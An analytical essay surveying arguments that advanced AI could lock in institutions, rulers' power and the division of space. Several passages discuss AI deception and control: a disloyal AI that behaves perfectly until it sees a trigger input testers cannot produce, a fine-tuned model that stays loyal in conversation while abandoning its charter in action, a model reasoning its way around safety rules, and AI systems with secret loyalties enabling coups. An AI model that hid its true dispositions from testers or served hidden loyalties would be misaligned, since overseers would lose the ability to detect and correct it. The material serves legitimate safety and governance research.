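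MacAskill then asks why people who accept that judgement should refuse to judge between a world dominated by the United States after AGI arrives and one dominated by China. A sceptic can reply that human societies resemble one another far more than they resemble anything AI systems might build. MacAskill answers that futures under human control could still differ dramatically in value. But a sceptic might accept this and still doubt that anyone can tell in advance which event leads to the better future, as when we have no reason to prefer either of two contenders for world power. Such a person can believe that an AI takeover would be bad without having an opinion about the contenders. To persuade them, MacAskill needs to identify particular events whose effects would last and could be foreseen to be good or bad. His first candidate is an institution that AI systems enforce.

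## How AI systems could preserve an institution's goals

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue any of a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years. They do not claim that anyone is likely to build one. Perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goal they could not later change, or perhaps most people would reach similar conclusions about what is good if they thought for long enough. In either case, early events might have little influence on which of the many technically possible stable futures came about.

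As in Riedel's earlier notes, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume only human-level AI, and they allow for a period after its invention in which well-funded builders work on making it stable. They also assume that people can align an AI system, which means giving it the goals they intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably with advanced AI, but the three researchers think a stable institution would need to solve only a relatively easy version of the problem. An institution that already dominated the world could forbid rival AI systems, so its own could be slow and expensive. The AI's values also would not have to match the founders' perfectly. A founder might accept one slightly inaccurate transfer to a system that never had to hand over again, because the alternative would be an endless line of human successors, each a little less faithful than the last.

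Alignment may fail, or misaligned AI systems could take control while people are still working on it. The authors accept this, but reply that the likely alternative is a world run by misaligned AI, not one that stays under human control and open to change. This partly supports the idea that the future could soon be settled, although the paper does not examine how stable a world run by misaligned AI would be. It does not support the idea that people could choose the outcome.

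### Storing a goal in a mind

Writing preserves goals badly because any written rule eventually has to be applied to a case that its writers did not consider. The people who wrote the Bible influenced the world for far longer than people who left no texts, but nobody can find out what they would have thought about the moral problems that new technologies create.

An institution could preserve its goals by storing a mind that can answer new questions. This could be a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. It could also be an AI system that discusses difficult cases with the founders at length and keeps a large amount of data about them, so that it can later predict what they would have said. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could use such minds to keep decisions democratic, ban weapons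 of mass destruction, maintain reverence for a religion, or always do what some group of people would have wanted. The last goal requires a good model of the group rather than a list of rules.

Copies of an emulated person might come into conflict because each cared most about its own happiness, and human values change for many reasons that a founder would want to exclude. The authors therefore expect purpose-built AI to preserve an institution's goals better, and they think it will arrive earlier than emulation. Some goals would be unsuitable for any kind of mind to preserve. A founder might object to locking anything in, or prescribe a way of making decisions that cannot itself stay stable for long.

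### Error correction

A stored mind is a very long string of digits, and hardware errors occasionally change one. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and, where they differ, use the digit that most of them share.

Suppose that each copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, which is far worse than real hardware. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if two or three of them are, and the probability of that is

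3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 percent. With five copies, at least three must be wrong, which happens about 0.001 percent of the time. Each further pair of copies reduces the risk by a factor of nearly 30. The vote has to happen regularly, so that the institution can replace a damaged copy before too many others fail. For storage and transmission there are also codes that achieve the same reliability much more cheaply, by adding a modest proportion of extra digits instead of whole copies.

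An error in one step of an AI system's computation can spoil every step after it. The remedy is to run each step on several machines and pass on the most common output. If each machine makes an error 1 percent of the time, a million-step calculation with eleven machines per step has about a 0.04 percent chance of going wrong. A billion-step calculation, though a thousand times longer, needs only four more machines per step to be about as safe.

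The general rule follows from this pattern. If a calculation has w steps, keeping the total risk constant requires the risk at each step to fall in proportion to 1/w. Since every added pair of machines divides that risk by roughly the same factor, the number of machines needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of w. Multiplying the number of steps by the number of machines gives a total on the order of w log w operations, which is affordable even when w is enormous. (The machines that count the votes can fail too, but computer scientists have known since the 1950s how to keep such failures from spreading.)

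This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 gives the chance of two failures only if the first does not make the second more likely. But a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy on it, and a bug in software common to all the machines could corrupt every copy at once. If the chance of such corruption is 1 in 10,000, the risk of losing them all cannot fall below 0.01 percent, however many copies there are. Keeping the copies far apart helps against meteors but not against shared bugs.

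### Value drift

Error correction can keep a system's stored data from changing. But a useful system has to learn, so some of its data must change, and a vote among machines running copies of the system can't show whether a change in its knowledge has also changed its goals. For example, an AI system that enforces a ban on some weapon might read accurate history, reason correctly, and conclude that such bans do more harm than good. All the machines would agree on this conclusion, since no hardware had failed.

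The problem would be easier if an AI kept its goals separate from its beliefs, perhaps as an explicit formula for scoring outcomes. It could then learn anything without changing the formula. Human values, however, appear to be spread across many intuitions, rules of thumb and habits of thought. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that if AGI resembles us in this respect, new experiences might occasionally shift its values. Even a separate formula would have to refer to things in the world, such as persons or weapons, and new knowledge can change what an AI counts as a person or a weapon.

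Their main remedy is to go back to an earlier version. When a decision is important, the institution starts up a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no opportunity to drift, and asks it to judge. It can also return systems that do routine work to a tested state as often as it likes. The price is ignorance. The original knows nothing about the centuries since its creation, somebody has to brief it, and the briefing may influence its answer. Nor could a researcher who lost all her memories every evening finish a long project. (If AI systems can suffer or have interests of their own, resetting them might also be seriously wrong, a question the authors raise but leave open.)

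Some systems would therefore have to learn for long periods while fresher ones supervised them. A supervisor would only need to prevent disasters, not understand every choice. But a good decision can easily sound terrible in summary, and a supervisor that vetoed everything alarming would stop useful work.

The supervisor must also be able to follow the other system's reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies language models that learn new kinds of reasoning task by trial and error and are rewarded for answers that a program can verify. The language they reason in drifts, and models of the same type that train separately on the same task become harder for one another to understand. This suggests that an old version is likely to fail to understand its successor, though the two cases are not quite the same. The paper also proves that this kind of training cannot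 limit the drift without limiting the expected reward. An institution that cared more about stability than performance could accept that limit on reward.

Another remedy is to start several copies of the original, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let them debate and vote. This should remove random drift, much as some militaries require two operators to launch a nuclear weapon. It uses more computing power and, like error correction, assumes that errors are independent. That assumption is much harder to defend here, because identical minds may all find the same bad argument convincing.

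The institution could also test its systems in simulated emergencies and inspect their internal computations. However, some situations are easy to recognise but very hard to simulate. For example, nobody can now find the prime factors of certain huge numbers, but anyone who saw the factors could check them by multiplication. A disloyal AI could behave perfectly until it saw those factors, and its testers could not produce them in advance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising systems whenever they encounter such an input, and reading their intentions directly if the tools for doing so become good enough.

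If this seemed too risky, the institution could restrict what its AI systems think about. It could train simple filters to recognise troublesome arguments, stop research in philosophy, or halt technological change so that no unfamiliar cases arose. These restrictions could preserve even values that would not hold up under examination. The institution would lose whatever it might have learned, and if it stopped technology too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

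One objection to the argument that AI could preserve an institution's goals is that careful reflection might lead institutions with very different founders to the same values, perhaps because there are moral truths that any sufficiently thoughtful mind would discover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that in that case it would not be feasible to stabilise many different sets of values in institutions that pursued philosophy wherever it led. Their claim would hold only for institutions that forbade some lines of thought. The objection is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because the founders most able to preserve their original opinions would then be those least willing to question them.

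Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate, for practical purposes, any internal source of drift it wanted to. They say they have no argument that rules out every possible source.

### A constitution enforced by AI

MacAskill combines these steps in an example. A government with no rivals trains an AI to understand a constitution and to want to enforce it. The government then either lets the AI run the country or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution and consult the AI when in doubt. It stores copies of the AI in many places. As the enforcing systems learn and change, the government reloads the original AI to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, so that the Supreme Court would no longer have to interpret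 it.

It is fairly easy to see how such a system could enforce a clear rule, but interpretation is harder. Suppose the constitution gives every adult one vote, and two centuries later people can copy their minds onto computers in a few minutes. A candidate could win an election by making a million copies of herself the night before. The AI in charge of elections decides that a copy may vote after living separately from the original person for ten years. This decision could be a sign that the AI has drifted, or it could be a sensible application of the old rule to a new situation.

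Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give three signs of drift that an institution could look for. The first is that the new judgment plainly contradicts values that the original version had stated clearly, but here the constitution doesn't mention copies. The second is that the original AI, after hearing a fair summary of the ruling, is confident that its successor has broken a rule it never wanted broken. In this case, the original AI might well be unsure. The third is that the answer depends on something that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which the AI hears the evidence. If copies of the original AI approve the ten-year rule when they first hear about the rigged election, but reject it when they first hear about a copied woman who has worked and paid taxes for nine years without a vote, then the original AI has no settled opinion to preserve.

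The institution could hold a majority vote among these copies and make the result binding everywhere, which would at least stop its branches from developing different rules. But the copies would be making a new decision rather than recovering an old one. The institution could instead forbid people to copy their minds, which would avoid the question but stop everyone who wanted to be copied.

Preserved copies of Madison and Hamilton would have had the same trouble. In 1791 Hamilton argued that the Constitution allowed Congress to charter a national bank, and Madison argued that it did not. In 1816, as president, Madison signed the bill for a second national bank. He had come to think that long practice had settled the constitutional question. Whether this change was drift or learning depends on what he was supposed to preserve, and restoring a copy of the younger Madison would not settle that.

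An AI could enforce a constitution faithfully for a very long time even though the founders had not decided most of what it enforced. How much this matters depends on how much interpretation the goal needs. A commitment to democracy needs a great deal. A ban on nuclear weapons needs fairly little, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an AI enforcing such a ban could get the borderline cases wrong and still prevent every flagrant violation.

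The method does not require a world government. MacAskill notes that a single country could use it within its borders, and that two countries could use it to make a treaty binding. Each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AI was aligned with the treaty, which would require understanding the inside of AI systems much better than anyone does now. If they could do this, both might gain, since rivals often fight or waste money on arms only because neither can trust the other's promises. An AI built to enforce the treaty would prevent either country from breaking it later, but would also bind them to any mistakes they had made in drafting it.

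### What further training does to a model's values

Today's language models are trained in several stages, so researchers can test whether the values acquired in one stage survive the next. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) put 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion to models at many points in their training, and used another model to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Values changed quickly during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In one model, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of that stage.

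The next stage, which teaches a model to prefer some answers to others, usually changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training data, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard collections tend to express the same values. When they constructed pairs of answers that differed clearly in values, this stage could reshape the models' values too.

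A small amount of conflicting training data may be enough to turn an AI system away from an institution's goals. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit favoured the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 2 percent of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced that figure to 13 percent. The altered model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so an institution that tested loyalty by interviewing its AI systems would have missed the change.

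A third experiment deals more directly with interpretation. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught an open model a short constitution that included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through this second training, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 60 percent of such requests, compared with 82 percent for a model that had never been taught the constitution. By the end, the two were about equally harmful. The first model still had the rules in some sense, but it had learned to interpret them away. Before 92 percent of its harmful answers, it reasoned that the rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade knife was only a small weapon, compared with 34 percent for the other model. Showing the model the constitution again did not restore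 its refusals.

Other results are more encouraging about keeping values stable. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used 5 percent of one stage of a model's training at OpenAI to reward traits such as honesty and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 independent tests, the model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training. It also lost less of its good behaviour when the researchers later trained it to give unsafe medical answers, although they have not isolated the reason.

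The kind of further training matters as well. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), training on subtly harmful medical advice made models much more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, while training on correct advice had a far smaller effect. Values may last longer if a model acquires them in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge body of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the effects of changing that text persisted through the later stages and through additional training on harmless material. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases what a model learned from earlier fine-tuning but not what it learned in pretraining. Baines and colleagues added their charter after pretraining,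 so their results do not contradict these findings.

These experiments are good evidence that trained values do not stay fixed by default. They are weaker evidence against *AGI and Lock-in*, which is about institutions that would spend heavily to keep values fixed. In the most striking cases, the researchers deliberately rewarded the model for breaking its rules, whereas an institution would control its own training. It could also keep the original model and train only a copy. Restoring the original would completely undo the damage in the charter experiment, if somebody noticed it. The more worrying result for such an institution is therefore that the altered model still sounded loyal, because this could hide the damage.

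How far the experiments apply also depends on how future AI systems learn. The experiments apply directly to long-serving systems that learn as current models do in training, by changing their weights (the numbers that determine all their behaviour), but much less to systems that mostly keep their weights fixed and consult notes. The encouraging results cover only a few rounds of training on models well short of AGI, so they cannot show that values would survive for a million years.

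### Disasters and very long times

An institution that solved these problems would still have to survive physically. Software is easy to copy, so the institution could keep its records and AI systems in many places, along with equipment for rebuilding, and replace whatever it lost. It could then recover from a local disaster such as an earthquake, and only something that struck everywhere at once could end it. Natural disasters on that scale are rare. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, they would threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust that blocked the Sun for a few years, and AI systems with another source of energy could wait for the dust to clear. Whether the institution could withstand a deliberate attack would depend on how much power it already had.

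In the very long run, the institution would have to spread into space. The distance between copies would protect them from a shared disaster but make it harder to keep them alike. On Earth, every branch can consult the same central interpreter within a fraction of a second. A question and its answer would take years to travel between stars, and could take more than a hundred thousand years across the galaxy. Distant branches would therefore have to interpret the goal for themselves, and might slowly come to disagree.

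Other civilisations might interfere too. According to the models that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider best, we will probably not see one for billions of years. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled all the reachable galaxies would then never meet an outsider again.

The authors regard the steps on preserving information and preventing disruption as solid, and the steps on aligning AI systems and preventing drift as somewhat less certain. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology to do so. Remaining stable for a trillion years would require space travel. It would also leave time for physical events that nobody can now foresee, since the universe is only about 13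 billion years old.

Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman still think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. More cautiously, they say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 percent. Both estimates are about whether such a society is possible. The chance that one will exist must be lower, because somebody would also have to want it, gain enough power or agreement to build it, and succeed. The paper does not estimate the probability of any of these.

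## How early holders of power and territory could keep them

An institution whose goals never changed could still fall to an invading army or to its own generals. No government has lasted more than a few thousand years, and most have lasted far less. This record doesn't rule out a future in which rulers and borders stop changing. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. To judge whether history would settle too, we need to know what made past regimes fall and whether advanced AI would remove those causes. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, discusses four of them: foreign intervention, new technology, rebellion, and the ageing and death of rulers.

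### Invasion, invention and rebellion

Outsiders can destroy a state, as Spanish conquistadors and their native allies destroyed the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. They can also unsettle a state without conquering it. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after a US fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no threat from foreigners, but AI would not by itself create a world government. AI therefore removes this cause of failure only if it helps somebody unite the world or makes states impossible to invade.

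New technology changes which values and institutions succeed. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have invented essentially every possible technology. MacAskill expects this effect to weaken before then, as fewer discoveries remain, and he expects better forecasting to help rulers avoid many mistakes. But on the way to maturity, AI would probably bring new technologies faster than ever, so rulers would face the greatest danger from invention while they were trying to establish themselves.

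Rulers who refuse to change might also lose to rivals who adapt. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that an institution can keep its goals while improving its methods. If rulers can give AI systems any goal they like, systems devoted to building cathedrals could be as good at designing weapons as systems devoted to conquest. This answer is weaker for a ruler who protects his values by restricting research, because such restrictions slow growth. If his economy starts a thousand times larger than a rival's but grows by 2 percent a year while the rival's grows by 3 percent, the rival catches up after about 700 years. To rule for millions of years, he would have to stop the rival from growing, or the rival would have to run out of room to grow.

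Some rebellions succeed because soldiers and police join them or stand aside. A ruler whose army and police consisted of loyal AI systems would not face this danger. Other rebellions succeed even though the regime's supporters keep fighting the rebels, and a ruler has to be far stronger than the population to prevent those.

One extreme way to keep power and territory would be to have a loyal AI system watch each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware that, according to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, could probably match the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost almost $88,000, several times the world's average income. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest of these rates, the annual cost would be about $2,400 after twenty years, and an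 economy run by AI could be much richer than ours.

They think far less surveillance would probably be enough. The ruler would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or escaping to unclaimed parts of space. They are most doubtful about cybersecurity, since a hack might cripple a world with one centre of power but not one with many. They also point out that a government safe from revolution could still let its people change it by voting.

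### Would an ageless dictator rule for ever?

Better medicine might remove ageing directly, but researchers disagree about how much this would change politics. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks it would matter a great deal. In *What the Future Holds* (Econlib, 2005), extracted from a book chapter, he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China moved towards a market economy after Mao died. He asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or only by accident.

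Caplan argues that such a regime can last if it finds loyal successors. But as long as freer countries exist, it must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders see abroad demoralises them. In *What the Future Holds* he concludes that the great dangers are technology that helps solve the problem of succession and political movement towards world government.

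Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report Caplan's estimate that Stalin would have had an 80 percent chance of still ruling Russia if his programme to make himself immortal had succeeded. Sandberg, their podcast guest, disagreed. He had used databases of political leaders to model how age affects a leader's chance of losing power. When he removed the effect of ageing, authoritarian leaders stayed in power on average only four years longer than the current twelve or so. Sandberg said that few dictators die at home in bed, because most fall to the ambitious people around them.

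If dictators ruled for sixteen years on average and faced the same risk of losing power every year, a dictator would have about a 1.5 percent chance of lasting the 65 years between Stalin's death and the interview. Caplan's 80 percent requires a yearly risk of only about a third of a percent. Stalin was much more secure than the average dictator, since he had killed most of his possible rivals. Sandberg himself says that the risk is typically high in the first years and then declines. The figure for Stalin is probably between 1.5 and 80 percent, but the averages aren't enough to narrow that range.

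Sandberg and Caplan also measure different things. If a general overthrows a dictator and continues his policies, Sandberg's model counts the end of a reign, although little has changed. The deaths of Stalin and Mao ended only two reigns but changed life for hundreds of millions of people. For lock-in, a few extremely long reigns matter more than the average length of a reign. Nobody has ruled for two centuries, so records of past leaders cannot show how common such reigns would be without ageing.

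Jacob Nyrup, a researcher at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Possible explanations include medical progress and better methods of holding on to power. Sandberg suggests term limits for people who never leave their jobs, but these work only if someone else can remove the ruler.

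### Designed successors and chosen beliefs

A ruler's values can outlast the ruler, and MacAskill thinks the survival of values matters much more than the survival of any particular person or regime. He imagines, for example, Stalin copying his mind onto computers in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Designing successors might be easier than copying oneself. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences, and parents might one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. In *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan quotes a cruder method he had imagined earlier. Political orientation is partly genetic, so a totalitarian regime might defend itself with genetic tests instead of searching for sceptical thoughts. According to MacAskill, a regime that could design its whole population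 to support it would not need to spy on anyone.

Caplan thinks genetic engineering would be dangerous if governments controlled it but a fantastic opportunity for parents. MacAskill is less confident about parents. If people in 1850 could have chosen their children's convictions, many would have chosen daughters who did not want the vote. He cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and he thinks moral progress may work the same way. The evidence for Planck's suggestion is mixed. As Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris, some scientific revolutions have swept through universities without older scientists dying first. If moral views also change through argument, designed children would slow moral progress less, provided their parents had left them open to argument.

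People might also fix their own beliefs. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes himself incapable of doubt, and an extremist who proves her loyalty to a party by making it irrevocable. Someone could also choose to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep that preference, and would then have no wish to change it. Many people would surely refuse, since they enjoy learning and changing their minds, but they could still fix their beliefs later, and those who had done so would not go back. Among people who never die, the proportion with fixed beliefs could therefore only rise. This matters for the long-term future mainly if the people with fixed beliefs also keep power for an extremely long time.

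### Taking power with fewer helpers

All these methods require somebody to hold power already. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could seize it. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government, and any of them may refuse. AI systems that surpassed the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyber offence could remove this dependence. Davidson and colleagues think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to stage such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

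Davidson and colleagues describe three developments that would make a coup more likely. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally instead of to the law. AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A few officials or executives could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to gain power. To reduce these risks, they recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties and sharing access to the most advanced ones among several parties. If they are right, protection against coups will depend less on whether thousands of soldiers and officials obey, and more on how a few organisations design and share their AI systems.

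Power could also become concentrated without a coup. MacAskill expects that if AI rapidly improves itself, a country with a small lead could soon be far ahead of all the others. That country might remain a democracy. MacAskill points out that if a dictator came to rule the world instead, nobody could make him listen to opposing arguments, and that people who seek such power are more likely than others to be sadistic or narcissistic.

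*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the probability of that worst-case outcome below 1 percent, using what the organisation calls a highly simplified calculation. MacAskill thinks a globally dominant country, company or alliance is "reasonably likely" in the decades after AGI. The two views are compatible because such a power need not be totalitarian.

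### Lock-in escape velocity

A new ruler of the world would probably not be permanently secure at first. MacAskill argues that this may not matter, because rulers can use each period of security to obtain a longer one. A government very likely to last ten years can use that time to make itself very likely to last another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether the process leads to permanent rule depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the chance of losing power is 10 percent in the first stage and halves at each later stage. The chance of never losing it is then

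0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81,

or about 81 percent. If the risk stays at 10 percent in every stage, the chance of surviving 20 stages is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero.

Because each stage is twice as long as the last, however, even a constant 10 percent risk per stage would be remarkable. Twenty stages, starting with one of ten years, would last more than ten million years. A regime whose risk stayed at 10 percent, never reaching escape velocity, would have a roughly even chance of lasting a thousand years and a 12 percent chance of lasting ten million. To reach the 81 percent chance of survival, it would have to cut its yearly risk by about three quarters at each stage, from around 1 percent to 0.25 percent and then to 0.06 percent.

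A regime has a chance of lasting for ever only if its risks of falling in each stage add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves at each stage, the total is 20 percent. If the risks are 10 percent, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 percent and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so the regime would eventually fall.

For the risk to keep falling fast enough, rulers would have to remove causes of failure faster than new ones appeared, and they and their successors would have to keep wanting to. They would also have to be able to reduce every danger, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. A fixed risk of one in a million per year would end a regime after about a million years on average, but that is long enough for most of the worries about lock-in to apply even without perfect success.

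Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain why rulers might begin this process without intending to rule forever. They would not need to commit all the resources at the start, possess all the technology, or know exactly what they wanted to preserve. If AI made history move ten times faster, someone with forty years left to live would see four centuries' worth of wars and upheavals. Leaders might therefore need an exceptionally stable system just to live out their lives safely, and once they had built it, making it last longer could take few additional resources. A society that only wanted time to reflect on its values might go through the same stages.

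MacAskill suggests that the process could already be under way. If the United States develops superintelligence first and then builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas, the founders who wrote those ideas into the Constitution will have steered the long-term future in a direction they would have liked. This is possible, but the ideas have survived for only 250 years, with a civil war in that time, which is not much evidence that the risk to them has been falling at each stage.

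### Dividing up the stars

Rulers on Earth would have to keep holding down their rivals, but in space, distance might make that unnecessary. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated the energy needed to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. In their scenario, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The first collectors power the mining of material for more, so the work accelerates. It takes about 31 years, and most of the planet is dismantled in the last four.

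The version that needs the most energy uses fusion rockets to slow the probes down when they arrive. Each probe weighs 15 tonnes, leaves at 80 percent of the speed of light and carries about 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. Sending two probes to each of 760 million galaxies takes 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. If the launchers waste half the energy they receive, and the swarm captures a third of the Sun's output (1.27 × 10²⁶ watts), the swarm has to run for

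(2 × 1.37 × 10³⁰) / (1.27 × 10²⁶) ≈ 21,600 seconds,

which is the six hours of the title.

This result depends on Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption that the part of the probe that copies itself, including its AI, weighs only 30 grams. They argue that this is reasonable because a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree. With a 500-tonne machine, based on a cautious design from 1980, the same launches would need 11,400 years of the swarm's power, which is still short compared with the age of the galaxy.

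The estimate covers only the launch, and a probe would still take millions of years to reach the nearest large galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg assume only that the technology will become available over the next few millennia. MacAskill thinks widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after AI starts to improve itself rapidly. The energy figures are consistent with his view, but it also requires AI to develop in years or decades technology that might otherwise take humanity thousands of years.

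Settlers could keep what they claimed if space turned out to be defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory there took far fewer resources than conquering it. On Earth, defenders have never kept such an advantage, since attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches. MacAskill thinks the advantage might last between the stars, especially if defenders still had it once there were no new weapons to invent. An attacker has to carry everything across light years, including the fuel for slowing down, whereas a defender can draw on the energy of a whole star. Fast ships are also fragile. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a ship that hit a dust particle of about a billionth of a gram at 99 percent of the speed of light would have to withstand the equivalent of a grenade blast.

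On the other hand, speed would help anyone who wanted to destroy a settlement rather than occupy it. If one of the 15-tonne probes did not slow down, it would hit a planet with the energy of about 200,000 one-megaton nuclear bombs. Defenders spread widely around their star might survive such attacks, but nobody knows whether defence would be easier than attack. If it were not, the first division of territory might be no more permanent than borders on Earth.

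If defence dominates attack, how the stars are first divided could matter for as long as they last. Owners might later sell or give away some of their star systems, but their eventual holdings would still depend heavily on that first division.

Without any agreement, space would presumably be settled first come, first served, and the groups that were most powerful when settlement began could take almost everything. But a faster probe could overtake one launched earlier. A probe travelling at half the speed of light takes 2,000 years to reach a star 1,000 light years away. One travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light takes about 1,010 years, so it could leave 980 years later and still arrive first. An early leader might therefore try to stop anyone else from launching.

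An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, as well as people with unusual aims. Someone who mainly wants a good life for her family gains little from a distant galaxy and might sell her claim cheaply, while someone who wants to fill the universe with temples would bid everything he had. If everyone received a share of the proceeds, though, an auction would at least compensate people who got no stars.

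A negotiated division would not have to favor the strongest or the richest, but people would have to agree on a principle, and MacAskill warns that they might choose a misguided one. Equal shares per country would give India only as much as Luxembourg, while equal shares per person would give it about two thousand times as much as Luxembourg. Neither principle settles what AI systems or future generations should receive. Bargaining power would also affect the result, because a country that could launch on its own would have less reason to compromise.

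People would have to make any such agreement, or any other rule they might want all their descendants to follow, before the ships left, because nobody could catch up with them to enforce it. One example of lock-in from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman is a future in which many independent groups send settlers in different directions, making global coordination permanently infeasible. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, the speaker notes that all humans still live on one planet or just above it, and suggests that we might want to settle some things before we disperse. But a rule made before then would lock in whatever people believed at the time, and a society that waited until it knew better might lose the chance to make one.

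Distant colonies' values could also drift apart, which could defeat the founders' purposes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that each expedition could start with stable values and carry the same procedure for settling differences with any branch it met later. Even if that failed, the original division of territory could survive, because the settlers' descendants might reject everything their founders believed and still hold the same stars. The first allocation would then permanently affect who held power, but people today could hardly predict whether the effects would be good.

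Alien civilisations might eventually take the territory, since they could already be stronger than any institution from Earth when the two met. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than two and a half million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. Perhaps we see no alien probes because technological civilisations are extremely rare, in which case the first human settlers could hold their stars undisturbed for a very long time. But spreading through space may instead be much harder than Armstrong and Sandberg believe, or most civilisations may destroy themselves before they try it. Either would make it less likely that humanity will ever settle other stars.

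## How lock-in can arise without anyone choosing it

Some lock-in is deliberate, as when rulers entrench themselves or settlers claim stars. But it can also arise when people are each only choosing a tool, a source of advice or a cheaper way to get work done, and their combined choices become hard to reverse. QWERTY spread this way, and Arthur's model of competing technologies is a simple account of how it can happen.

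Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines a long line of buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A buyer's payoff from either technology is

own preference + r × (number of people already using it),

where r, the return for each existing user, is the source of the increasing returns.

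Suppose a buyer values B at 10 units more than A, and r is 0.1. If A leads by 80 users, its lead is worth 8 units to her, so she still buys B. If A leads by more than 100, its lead is worth more than 10 units, so she buys A. The threshold is the difference in preference divided by r, or 10/0.1 = 100. Once A's lead passes this threshold, every buyer chooses A, even those who prefer B, and every purchase adds to the lead.

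Unlike the Pólya urn, this model has a definite moment of lock-in, but an observer could easily miss it. If A's supporters also prefer it by 10 units, each buyer raises or lowers the lead by one, as if by a coin toss. It takes about 10,000 buyers, on average, for either technology to get 100 ahead. The winner is then locked in with only about 50.5 percent of the users.

The better-liked technology doesn't always win. If A's supporters prefer it by 20 units instead of 10, B needs a lead of 200 to win them over, while A still needs only 100 to win over B's supporters. B still wins one time in three, even though A's supporters lose twice as much when B wins as B's supporters lose when A wins.

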